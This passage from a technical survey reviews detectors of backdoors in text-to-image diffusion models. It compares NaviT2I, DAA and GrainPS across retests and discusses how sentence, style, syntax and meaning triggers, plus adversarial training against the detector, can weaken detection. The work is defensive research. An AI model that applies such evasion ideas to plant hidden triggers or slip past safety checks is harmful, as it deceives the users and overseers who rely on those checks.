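Step 1 isn't necessarily the best choice for every backdoor. Li and colleagues compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger for each of several attacks. How the differences changed over the denoising steps was similar for prompts under the same attack but varied between attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't be sure that its effect will be strongest at the first step.

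## How well the detector works in tests

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on the eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each backdoor, they took 1,000 captions from MS-COCO and inserted the trigger into 500 of them. The other 500 were the clean prompts, so the clean and triggered prompts used different captions.

Six of the backdoors could be tested with any caption. EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor only work on captions that mention a cat or a car, so for these two the researchers collected 1,000 captions with that word and changed, for example, "cat" to "beautiful cat" in half of them. The table gives the results in per cent. For comparison, the last column shows the best earlier detector, T2IShield's covariance test.

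| Backdoor | NaviT2I, AUROC | NaviT2I, accuracy | Covariance test, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 99.9 | 91.2 | 86.1 |
| Rickrolling, attribute | 99.8 | 91.8 | 66.1 |
| BadT2I, one token | 97.0 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 89.7 | 79.2 | 56.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, one token | 98.9 | 94.5 | 84.5 |
| VillanDiffusion, several tokens | 99.9 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Personalisation | 99.8 | 95.6 | 56.5 |
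| EvilEdit | 85.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 |
| Average | 96.3 | 89.3 | 67.6 |

NaviT2I was more accurate on every backdoor, and by more than 20 points on the five whose target is not the whole image. Trigger dominance fails in these five cases, so the result supports looking for one unusually influential token.

NaviT2I is clearly worst at detecting EvilEdit. EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor both replace one object with another, but NaviT2I detects the personalisation backdoor almost perfectly, so the target can't fully explain the difference. The triggers are a more likely reason. EvilEdit's trigger is two common words, while the personalisation trigger contains a newly learned token unlike any ordinary word. Masking "beautiful" in an EvilEdit prompt turns a zebra back into a cat. That may not be a much bigger change than masking "cat" in a clean caption, which removes the main subject.

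### What the accuracy says about false alarms

NaviT2I's accuracy on the first Rickrolling backdoor is almost nine points lower than its AUROC. The scores separate clean and triggered prompts nearly perfectly, so the threshold must be in the wrong place.

It is possible to work out which way it is wrong. Let $f$ be the false alarm rate and $g$ the share of triggered prompts that the detector misses. Half the prompts contain a trigger, so an accuracy of 91.2% means that $f+g$ is 17.6%. Every clean prompt that causes a false alarm also scores higher than every triggered prompt that the detector misses. These pairs all count against the AUROC, which gives

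$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-fg.$$

With an AUROC of 99.9%, $fg$ is at most about 0.001, so one of the two rates must be about 17% and the other less than 1%. The threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average clean score, so the 17% is almost certainly the false alarm rate. That would mean NaviT2I caught practically every trigger but also flagged about one clean caption in six.

For the "mignneko" backdoor, the accuracy of 98.9% means the false alarm rate was at most 2.2%. The same threshold rule therefore produced very different false alarm rates on two models, neither close to the 11.5% that a normal distribution would give. A defender who wants a particular rate would do better to count how many held-out clean prompts exceed the threshold than to rely on the multiplier.

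A later test suggests that the threshold still works on similar text. Zhai and colleagues ran the detector on Flickr captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, without changing the threshold. The average AUROC was 97.0%, and the average accuracy was 88.3%, only one point lower than before. This was a fairly easy test, because Flickr captions are also short descriptions of photographs and the two versions of Stable Diffusion have the same design.

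### Triggers that don't work, and clean prompts that do

EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor were less reliable on MS-COCO captions, so for these two Zhai and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that produced the target. They describe no such filter for the other six backdoors.

There is a good argument for filtering. A trigger that fails does no harm, and a detector that ignores it has arguably made no mistake. But filtering makes the test easier. If a share $p$ of the triggered prompts failed and those prompts scored like clean ones, the AUROC would be

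$$(1-p)\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{filtered}}+p\times 50\%.$$

NaviT2I's 85.5% on EvilEdit is its score on successful attacks. If one in five attacks in the test had failed, the score would be 78.4%.

BadT2I's sentence trigger has the opposite problem. Zhai and colleagues found that 7.0% of clean prompts produced the patch by accident, compared with none for the zero-width space. A detector may well respond to the backdoor in those prompts, which the test would count as a false alarm. If those prompts scored like triggered ones, they would lower the AUROC by about 3.5 points, roughly half of the gap between the two BadT2I triggers. The rest of the gap probably comes from the longer trigger itself.

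### Tests by other groups

Three other groups, which developed the detectors SET, NDDL and BlackMirror, have tested NaviT2I on their own backdoored models.

The SET group used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 MS-COCO prompts per attack, much like the original test. The NDDL group used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts people wrote for image models. The BlackMirror group also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, but had a language model write the prompts in the style of Flickr captions.

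Each table cell gives NaviT2I's AUROC followed by its accuracy, both in per cent. BlackMirror reports no AUROC, and the accuracy here is calculated from its detection and false alarm rates. For the original test, the table uses the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling and the one-token versions of VillanDiffusion and BadT2I.

| Backdoor | Zhai and colleagues | SET group | NDDL group | BlackMirror group |
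|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.9 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 88.2 | 89.1 / 88.0 | – / 92.0 |
| VillanDiffusion | 98.9 / 94.5 | 99.5 / 93.2 | – | – / 87.0 |
| BadT2I | 97.0 / 91.4 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 96.9 / 96.3 | – / 93.0 |
| EvilEdit | 85.5 / 71.7 | 70.8 / 61.2 | 95.5 / 94.8 | – / 72.0 |

On the first three backdoors, the accuracies are all between 87% and 97%, which is reassuring given how much the tests differ. On EvilEdit they range from 61%, which is nearly useless, to 95%, which is very good.

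BlackMirror is the only one of the four papers that reports false alarm rates for NaviT2I. The rate averaged 9.3% across eight backdoors, ranging from 4% for BadT2I's object backdoor to 18% for EvilEdit. NaviT2I caught 84.8% of triggered prompts on average.

These percentages are based on few prompts. The EvilEdit results are consistent with 31 detections among 50 triggered prompts and 9 false alarms among 50 clean ones, and the other columns are consistent with sets of about the same size. With 100 prompts, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, so its closeness to the original 71.7% may be partly luck.

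### An odd pattern in the NDDL results

The three accuracies measured for Rickrolling are close, at 91.2%, 88.2% and 88.0%. The AUROCs differ more, with two groups measuring 99.9% and the NDDL group measuring 89.1%.

The likely cause is how the NDDL group calculated AUROC. Its main table gives AUROC and accuracy for five detectors on five attacks, and the two numbers never differ by more than 1.1 points. In the original NaviT2I tests, they differ by seven points on average. The small differences in the NDDL table are what one would expect if the group had calculated AUROC from the detectors' yes-or-no decisions instead of their scores.

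The invented example with ten prompts shows why. At a threshold of 1.7, the accuracy was 80%, while the AUROC of the scores was 84%. If the tester had replaced each score with "flagged" or "not flagged" before computing the AUROC, 16 of the 25 pairs would have been in the right order and eight would have been ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would have been 20 out of 25, or 80%, the same as the accuracy.

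This is only a guess. If it were exactly right, the two figures should be identical with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, and in the NDDL table they mostly aren't. But if it is roughly right, the 89.1% is weak evidence of how well NaviT2I ranks prompts, and is better compared with the other groups' accuracies.

The backdoors also differed. The triggers included Cyrillic and Oriya characters, while BlackMirror used "ô", which it calls invisible although the circumflex can be seen. BlackMirror's target was also an object such as a cat rather than a leaping whale. The four Rickrolling results therefore come from at least three different backdoors, and I find it a little surprising that they agree as well as they do.

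### Why the EvilEdit results disagree

The quirk in the NDDL figures can't explain the gap on EvilEdit, where the accuracies differ even more than the AUROCs. Several differences between the tests probably contribute to that gap.

One difference between the tests is the choice of clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues used captions about cats for both the triggered and the clean prompts. The SET group put "beautiful cat" into 500 captions about cats but took its 500 clean prompts at random from MS-COCO. Its test therefore partly measures how well a detector distinguishes cat captions from other captions, which could raise or lower the score.

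The results for T2IShield's Frobenius test show some sign of such an effect. Its AUROC on EvilEdit was 51.2% when both halves were about cats, which is chance, but 36.3% in the SET group's test. A score that far below 50% means that the triggered prompts had attention maps less alike than those of the clean prompts. There is no obvious reason for a backdoor to cause this, but captions about cats may have maps that are less alike than those of the average caption.

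The SET group also doesn't mention filtering out failed triggers. If this were the only difference, NaviT2I would drop from 85.5% to 70.8% only if about 41% of the group's triggered prompts had failed. That seems like a lot, though Zhai and colleagues did find EvilEdit weak enough on these captions to need a filter.

The high NDDL result may have more to do with the prompts. Keyword lists tend to be longer than captions, and a longer prompt gives NaviT2I more ordinary words to average over, so a single strong token stands out more reliably. But the NDDL group doesn't explain how it got "beautiful cat" into its prompts. If it added the phrase to prompts about castles and spaceships, a zebra appearing in those images would be a much bigger change than a zebra replacing a cat.

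Finally, the groups may have tested different backdoored models. For the original tests, Zhai and colleagues downloaded four published models: the whole-prompt Rickrolling backdoor, BadT2I with the zero-width space, and both VillanDiffusion backdoors. They made the other four themselves, including the two with the lowest scores, EvilEdit and BadT2I with the sentence trigger. The same attack code can produce a stronger or weaker backdoor depending on its settings.

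None of these groups ran the obvious check of changing the prompts, the filter and the clean set one at a time on a single EvilEdit model.

### Even larger differences for other detectors

NaviT2I's results are fairly consistent compared with those of competing detectors. For example, T2IShield's covariance test had an AUROC of 62.1% on BadT2I's one-token trigger when Zhai and colleagues tested it, but 99.8% on BadT2I when the SET group did. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO.

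One possible cause is the choice of triggered prompts for training the covariance test. Training it on BadT2I prompts should give a far better score than training it on other attacks. The groups may also have used different targets. BadT2I can add a patch, but an example prompt about a motorbike in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they used a version that replaces an object. The SET group doesn't specify which version it tested.

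UFID's results vary too. Its AUROC on BadT2I was 47.6% in the original NaviT2I tests, 28.7% in the SET group's and 71.4% in the NDDL group's.

Measures that depend on a threshold can differ even more between tests. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues) reports that UFID caught only 3.2% of triggered prompts under EvilEdit, while the BlackMirror paper reports 66.7%. Much of this gap comes from the threshold. UFID flagged almost no prompts in the first test, with a false alarm rate of roughly 3%, but about half of all prompts in the second, with a false alarm rate of roughly 38%.

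Xu and colleagues tested their own detector, GrainPS, but not NaviT2I. GrainPS checks whether a word distorts the meaning of the objects in the prompt. Their test design is better than most. For each attack, they trained six backdoored models with different triggers and targets, ran 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts through each, and averaged the results, so a single trigger that is unusually easy or hard to detect affects the score much less. GrainPS had an average F1 score of 91.3%.

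The BlackMirror paper lists GrainPS next to NaviT2I, with F1 scores on EvilEdit of 86.9% for GrainPS and 68.9% for NaviT2I. But the GrainPS row almost exactly repeats the figures that Xu and colleagues published, and even its false alarm rates match those calculated from the published precision and recall. The 18-point gap is therefore not a fair comparison, because the two detectors were almost certainly tested on different models and prompts.

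### How much a lead of a few points is worth

Some of the variation is due to chance. With 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, an AUROC of 85.5% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, which accounts only for the choice of captions. EvilEdit test results differ by up to 25 points between groups, so a lead of three or four points in one paper is very weak evidence of which detector would do better on a new model.

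Comparisons within one paper are safer because every detector gets the same prompts, but the researchers know their own method best and have had the most time to tune it. Zhai and colleagues, the SET group, the NDDL group, Xu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each found that their own detector had the best average, and these results can't all hold in general.

The ranking also depends on which attacks are in the average. In the SET group's tests on five attacks, NaviT2I had an average AUROC of 85.0%, below the 86.0% of DAA-S, the stronger version of the detector by Wang and colleagues. One of the five attacks was IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure. On the other four, which have ordinary triggers, NaviT2I averaged 92.5% and DAA-S 88.0%.

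At least one re-test roughly agrees with the original. Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 87.7% over five attacks, only 1.7 points higher than the SET group's result. But this compares averages, and some of the triggers differed. In an example for EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues use the trigger "tq dog", whose meaningless pair of letters should make it easier to notice than "beautiful cat".

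In all four sets of its tests, NaviT2I beat both T2IShield and UFID on average, usually by more than ten points. It is reasonable to believe that NaviT2I is better than those two at detecting triggers made of tokens. The evidence for ranking it against newer detectors is much weaker.

### Newer attacks

The NDDL group also tested NaviT2I on two attacks from 2026. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its AUROC was 91.8% on MasqLoRA but only 80.4% on STEBA. The MasqLoRA result is what one might expect for a trigger made of ordinary words.

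### Larger and newer image models

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which have nearly identical networks. The NDDL paper repeats its tests on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that also uses a UNet.

| Backdoor | NaviT2I's AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NaviT2I's AUROC, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| EvilEdit | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| MasqLoRA | 91.8 | 90.9 |
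| Rickrolling | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| STEBA | 80.4 | 71.6 |

The average fell from 90.7% to 87.3%, with most of the drop coming from STEBA, where NaviT2I did worse than T2IShield, which scored 76.9%. Otherwise, the method seems to work with a larger UNet.

Diffusion transformers are a harder test for NaviT2I because its formulas were designed around the layers of a UNet. Zhai and colleagues planted both versions of Rickrolling in Stable Diffusion 3.5. With a whole image as the target, NaviT2I's AUROC was 99.9% and its accuracy was 88.7%, about the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With a style as the target, AUROC was 82.8% and accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 99.8% and 91.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhai and colleagues don't explain why this subtler version is harder to detect in the newer model.

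The NDDL group measured an AUROC of 82.5% and an accuracy of 83.8% for Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The AUROC looks close to the style result, but the group doesn't name the target, and its AUROC figures are doubtful. The accuracy is between the two that Zhai and colleagues found. On PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 87.0% and an accuracy of 85.5%.

NaviT2I was also worse at identifying the trigger. It picked out exactly the right tokens in 75.5% of triggered prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 78.2% on PixArt-α, compared with 93.3% for Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

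All of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 tests used Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder but not the denoiser. The tests therefore show that a transformer denoiser's activations can reveal a backdoor in the text encoder, but not whether NaviT2I can detect a backdoor in the transformer itself, like those BadT2I and EvilEdit plant in a UNet.

The newest model in any of these tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5, dates from 2024. None of the groups tested an image generator that is current in late 2026, so we don't know how well NaviT2I would work on one.

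## Triggers that no single word carries, and attackers who know the detector

NaviT2I masks one token at a time, so it can reveal a trigger only if one token matters far more than the others. A zero-width space is the ideal case, because masking it removes the whole trigger and nothing else. If the trigger is a sentence structure, there may be no such token.

### How the score goes flat

With a two-word trigger like "beautiful cat", masking either word normally disables the backdoor, so both words get high values. When the trigger is a whole sentence, such as "I like this photo.", NaviT2I masks only "like" and "photo". If the backdoor still partly works with either one missing, neither gets a very high value.

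A trigger can be the form of a question, as in "Is there a brown dog sleeping on the couch?" Masking "dog" or "couch" still leaves a question, and NaviT2I never masks "is" and "there", the words that make it a question, because they are stopwords. A trigger can also be a style, such as that of the Bible. Several words each contribute a little to the style, so the caption still sounds biblical without any one of them. If the trigger is the meaning of the whole prompt, however, every word could be essential.

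The table gives invented values for seven masked tokens in each case, with the scores that NaviT2I's formula would produce.

| Trigger | Values of the masked tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.44 |
| One token | 4.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 4.46 |
| Two words, both essential | 3.4, 3.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.62 |
| Sentence that half works with a word missing | 2.1, 1.8, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.19 |
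| Structure or style, no word essential | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.30 |
| Meaning, every word essential | 3.6, 3.3, 3.0, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7, 2.4 | 1.30 |

With the threshold of 1.96 from the earlier example, NaviT2I would catch the one-token and two-word triggers easily and the sentence trigger only narrowly. The last two prompts would go undetected, with lower scores than the clean prompt.

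Those two get the same score because the score is a ratio, and every value for the meaning trigger is exactly three times the value above it. The division keeps harmless prompts with a large overall effect from being flagged, but it also hides a trigger whose words all matter. A defender could also flag prompts whose raw values exceed a limit, which would catch the meaning trigger in this example but not structure or style triggers, whose values are all ordinary.

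Masking several words together might help, for example when a trigger token appears twice. But seven tokens make 21 pairs, so masking each pair as well would raise the number of denoising steps from 8 to 29. If the trigger is a sentence structure, breaking it up could require masking most of the sentence, which would change the activations a lot for a clean prompt too.

### What a sentence trigger costs the detector

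In tests by Zhai and colleagues, replacing BadT2I's zero-width space trigger with the sentence "I like this photo." lowered NaviT2I's AUROC from 97.0% to 89.7% and raised attack success from 97.8% to 100%. But the backdoor's patch also appeared in 7.0% of ordinary images, a false triggering rate they consider too conspicuous for practical use. This problem may be avoidable, since BadT2I's developers removed a similar one from their "I love diffusion" trigger.

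The trigger's words may raise the average in the score's denominator, but that can't be the main reason for the lower AUROC. When Zhai and colleagues left the upper half of the values out of the average, which should reduce this effect, the AUROC for the sentence trigger rose only from 88.7% to 90.2%. The main problem is probably that the largest value doesn't stand out enough, or that some clean prompts activate the backdoor by accident.

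The result also depends on the prompts. On the longer Flickr captions, which have about ten non-stopwords instead of six, the AUROC for the sentence trigger was 95.1%, although that test also used a different version of Stable Diffusion.

Finding the trigger's exact words is harder than flagging the prompt. In the NDDL paper, Li and colleagues report that NaviT2I identified the whole trigger in 96.8% of prompts with BadT2I's single token, 96.8% with MasqLoRA's "cool car", and 81.5% with the sentence. Going from one word to two didn't lower the rate, so the number of words doesn't fully explain the drop. It explains part of it, because a longer trigger gives the detector more chances to miss a word. If the detector found each of four words 96.8% of the time, independently, it would find all four only 88% of the time.

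### The Bible-style trigger

Zhai and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor with an implicit trigger, using BadT2I's method with captions rewritten in the style of the Bible. Training had difficulty converging, and the finished model drew the patch for only 28.5% of triggered prompts and for 16.3% of clean ones. They didn't count this as a successful attack and reported no AUROC for it, so the test doesn't show whether NaviT2I could detect a working style trigger.

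They also considered a trigger based on syntax, but decided against it because suitable sentences are rare in image caption datasets. They hypothesized that a UNet can't easily pick up features such as style because it takes in text through fairly simple cross-attention layers.

This is a lot to infer from one failed attempt. The model had learned something, since the patch was 12 percentage points more common with the trigger than without it. The denoiser also doesn't have to work out the style from separate words, because the text encoder has already mixed information from earlier words into each vector. Perhaps CLIP, which learned from image captions, barely represents biblical style. If so, the failure would have more to do with this particular style than with the denoiser.

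### A trigger made of grammar

IBA, a 2025 attack, uses syntax as its trigger and places the backdoor in the text encoder. The same four researchers designed IBA and T2IShield.

In the tests for SET, Li and colleagues ran the earlier detectors on IBA. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 54.9 | 52.1 |
| T2IShield, Frobenius test | 40.9 | 40.1 |
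| UFID | 13.7 | 50.0 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 5.5 | 49.2 |

NaviT2I did best of the four, but it is too inaccurate to use as a filter. If half the prompts contained a trigger, its 52.1% accuracy means it flagged triggered prompts only about four percentage points more often than clean ones. SET, the group's own detector, had an AUROC of 92.9%.

The covariance test failed differently. Its ranking was almost completely reversed, so IBA's attention maps were probably less alike than those of clean prompts. IBA's designers may have overcorrected when they suppressed the usual signs of a backdoor.

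UFID's 13.7% means that pictures from triggered prompts were generally more varied than pictures from clean ones. But UFID also scored below 50% on Rickrolling and BadT2I in these tests, so IBA may not be the only cause.

Two problems limit what these results show about syntax triggers in general. First, IBA uses a syntax trigger and also tries to hide its traces, and we can't tell from the test which of the two defeated NaviT2I. Second, Li and colleagues explain how they chose the prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA. If the triggered prompts had an unusual structure and the clean ones were ordinary captions, the scores partly measure how each detector responds to that structure, whether or not there is a backdoor.

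IBA doesn't strictly contradict Zhai and colleagues' hypothesis, which was about planting implicit triggers in the denoiser. A text encoder is much better suited to recognising grammar, because it combines the words of a prompt. But IBA makes the hypothesis much less reassuring for defenders, because an attacker who can't plant an implicit trigger in the denoiser can use the text encoder instead.

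The hypothesis about the denoiser looks doubtful too. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reported in February 2026 that T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I detected only 2% to 25.8% of prompts whose meaning triggered a backdoor in the cross-attention layers.

### An attacker who trains against the detector

An attacker could instead keep an ordinary trigger and try to hide its effect on the activations. Zhai and colleagues tested this with the zero-width space trigger from BadT2I. While planting the backdoor, they trained the model to keep its activations close to normal when the trigger was present, and they varied how strongly the training enforced this. FID measures image quality, and lower is better.

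| Pressure to look normal | FID | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | NaviT2I's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 98% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Very weak | 13.1 | 100% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Weak | 13.2 | 100% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Medium | 15.0 | 42% | 13% | 81.2% |
| Strong | 16.8 | 38% | 24% | not given |
| Very strong | 64.7 | 50% | 42% | not given |

Under very strong pressure, the model collapsed and produced only noise. The 50% and 42% in that row presumably come from an automatic check that mistook noise for the patch. Under strong and medium pressure, the model could still generate images, but the backdoor was ruined. Only weak pressure preserved both image generation and the backdoor, and NaviT2I still detected the trigger well in that case. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective.

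That is broadly fair, but even weak pressure to evade the detector helped the attacker somewhat. AUROC fell from 97.0% to 93.6%, which means that a clean prompt outscored a triggered one in 6.4% of pairs, up from 3.0%. Image quality hardly changed, and the backdoor worked every time.

The medium setting is the most informative. Only 42% of triggered prompts produced the patch. If the other 58% had looked like clean prompts to the detector, the AUROC could have been at most

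$$0.42\times100\%+0.58\times50\%=71\%.$$

It was 81.2%, so unless Zhai and colleagues left out the failed prompts, many of those prompts must still have had unusual activations. In this model, the training broke the link between the trigger and the patch before it hid the trigger. This is better evidence for NaviT2I than the AUROC alone, because it suggests that the backdoor is hard to separate from the unusual activations, at least by this training method.

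Still, a failed attack is weak evidence of security. It shows that one fairly obvious idea didn't work on one backdoor, which rules out the worst case, where the first thing an attacker tries defeats the detector. A different idea might work, or a more persistent attacker might make this one work. The test also used a one-token trigger, the easiest kind for NaviT2I to find.

The defenders who ran the test also had little reason to keep trying, because failing to break their own detector gave them a good result to publish. A real attacker can keep experimenting on a private copy and release only the model that works. A stronger test would have an independent group try several approaches and report the best one. IBA is closer to that, since its designers set out to build a stealthy attack and already knew how one of the detectors worked.

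### What a detector can guarantee in theory

No number of failed attacks can prove that a detector is secure, so it is natural to ask whether mathematics could. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class of functions.
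2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

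The defender can inspect the function completely, as NaviT2I's user can. The focus is on checking one input at a time, partly because Goldwasser and colleagues showed theoretically in 2022 that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by inspecting the model alone.

The crucial assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already treats some input differently and create the "backdoored" version by removing that exception. The defender then could not tell which function was the backdoored one.

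With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension $d$ measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's lowest achievable chance of error is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to 50%, the error rate of a random guess.

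To get this result, the defender uses the function's answers on a batch of random inputs to predict what it should answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. The batch has to be small enough that it probably contains no input whose answer the backdoor changed. The defender repeats the comparison with new batches and takes a majority vote.

For example, if $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, batches of about 200,000 inputs let the defender win at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, the batches must shrink to about 2,000, and the guaranteed win rate is no better than a coin toss. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because it makes the function more unusual. For an image model with hundreds of millions of weights, $d$ would presumably be so large that the calculation is useless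 in practice.

This method can also take far too long. Christiano and colleagues show that fast detection is possible whenever there is a fast algorithm for learning the class of functions, but that for Boolean circuits of moderate size, no fast detector can do noticeably better than guessing. The second result rests on two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast detector can work on every network, though detection may be much easier for networks produced by ordinary training.

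Triggers are easy to detect in decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, and the detector flags an input that needs unusually many tests. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in a trillion. Singling out so few inputs takes many tests, so the trigger must go through at least 20 in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing that many in the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

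This is loosely similar to NaviT2I, since both look for something unusual in how a model processes a particular input. But a rare exception in a decision tree has to create a long path, while a backdoor in an image model doesn't have to depend on a single token.

The game also differs from the situation of someone who has downloaded an image model. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which makes the defender's task harder than in the game, but they usually start from a public model that they didn't design. If the download is supposed to be plain Stable Diffusion, the defender can use a clean copy from a trusted source instead. Defence is harder when the model is customised and no clean version is available.

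## Detectors that read attention, the course of generation or the finished image

NaviT2I checks for one unusually influential token. Other groups have built detectors that measure other signals, such as how attention changes during generation or whether the image matches the prompt. Each group wanted to fix a particular failure of earlier detectors and had to make a new assumption about what triggers do.

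### Attention to the end of the prompt

CLIP's text encoder puts an end marker after the last word of every prompt. The marker's vector can reflect all the words before it, so it acts as a rough summary of the prompt. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), by the four researchers who designed T2IShield, tracks how attention to the marker changes as the model generates the image.

T2IShield averages each attention map over all 50 steps, so it loses information about when the map changed. DAA, by Wang and colleagues, keeps that information. They compared 1,500 clean and 1,500 triggered prompts under Rickrolling and found that the marker's map changed more slowly when the trigger was present. Their explanation is that attention normally starts on the summary and shifts to the important words as the image develops, while a trigger forces a learned pattern on the model and slows this shift.

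The simpler version, DAA-I, measures how much each map changes from one step to the next. It then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from that of the marker:

$$\text{DAA-I}=\sum_{j}\left[\Delta_{\text{end}}^{j}-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq\text{end}}\Delta_i^{j}\right],\qquad \Delta_i^{j}=\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert_F,$$

where $M_i^j$ is the map of token $i$ at step $j$ and $L$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the marker's map changes by 0.010 at each of three steps and the other maps by 0.007 on average. The score is 0.009. If a trigger slows the marker to 0.005, the score is −0.006. DAA-I flags a prompt at or below 0.00048, so in effect it asks whether the marker is slower than the other tokens.

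DAA-S also allows for the maps influencing each other. It treats them as points in a network, with stronger links between similar maps, and gives each point a number that changes according to

$$\dot{X}=FX+cAX.$$

$X$ holds the numbers, $A$ describes the links between them, and $c$ sets the strength of those links. $F$ makes each number decay, with the end marker's number decaying ten times as fast as the others. DAA-S then compares the marker with the rest as before. Wang and colleagues prove that this system always settles, but it does so for both clean and triggered prompts, so the proof doesn't explain why the score separates them.

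There is better evidence for using the end marker. When the researchers used the start marker or all the tokens instead, the average AUROC fell from about 87% to between 64% and 68%.

DAA is also very fast. It needs only five or six denoising steps, which took 0.32 seconds for DAA-I and 0.41 for DAA-S on an RTX 4090 graphics card. These are the first steps of normal generation, so checking a clean prompt adds almost no time, whereas NaviT2I's masked copies all require extra computation. Long prompts, which slow NaviT2I down, seem to improve DAA's detection. On Rickrolling prompts of 60 tokens or more, both versions of DAA had an AUROC close to 100%.

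DAA's main drawback is that it needs triggered prompts to choose its settings. For each attack, Wang and colleagues trained six backdoored models, used four to choose the steps and thresholds, and tested on the other two. For one choice of starting step, DAA-S's F1 score fell from 79.0% to 0.1% when the span increased from five steps to six, probably because the scores moved past a fixed threshold. A defender with only clean prompts would have no way of noticing this drop.

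Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by changing EvilEdit to leave the end marker's vector out of the edit. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%, while DAA-S's AUROC on the successful attacks fell only from 86.0% to 82.8%.

### A word and the object beside it

Xu and colleagues drew the attention maps for EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor and found that they looked much like those of a clean prompt, so their detector, GrainPS, uses the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute from the text. They assume that a trigger changes the meaning of at least one object word inside the denoiser, even if the rest of the picture stays the same.

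For the prompt "A beautiful cat sleeps on a couch", GrainPS works like this:

1. Find the object words with a grammar tagger. Here they are "cat" and "couch".
2. Pair every word in the prompt with each object word, which gives phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "beautiful couch".
3. Compute the keys and values for each phrase and for the object word alone, and average their cosine similarity over all the cross-attention layers.
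4. Subtract the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two texts.
5. Count the low scores for each word, with double weight if the word stands next to the object. Flag the prompt if the count reaches two.

The fourth step deals with words that change an object's meaning for good reason. A "motorcycle store" is rather different from a "store", and BERT knows this too. Suppose the similarity is 0.55 in the image model and 0.75 in BERT. The score is −0.20, above the threshold of −0.29. If "beautiful cat" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.40 in the image model but 0.90 in BERT, the score is −0.50. "Beautiful" is next to "cat", so this one low score counts as two and GrainPS flags the prompt. (Xu and colleagues write that the count must exceed two, but GrainPS could then never catch a trigger that affects a single object, so they presumably mean "reaches".)

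GrainPS needs very little clean data to set its threshold, which is the average of the lowest 5% of scores on clean prompts. The threshold was −0.291 with ten prompts and −0.276 with 10,000.

In the paper's own tests, GrainPS had an F1 score of 96.7% on Rickrolling, 93.1% on VillanDiffusion, 88.4% on personalisation and 86.9% on EvilEdit. T2IShield scored only 20.4% and 36.0% on the last two, so GrainPS did fix the failure it was meant to fix. However, its false alarm rate on EvilEdit was about 17%, which is high for a filter.

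Xu and colleagues measured 11.8 seconds per prompt for GrainPS, slightly less than the 13.1 for T2IShield. This is surprisingly slow, because GrainPS only encodes a few dozen short phrases and never runs the denoiser. A better implementation could probably be much faster.

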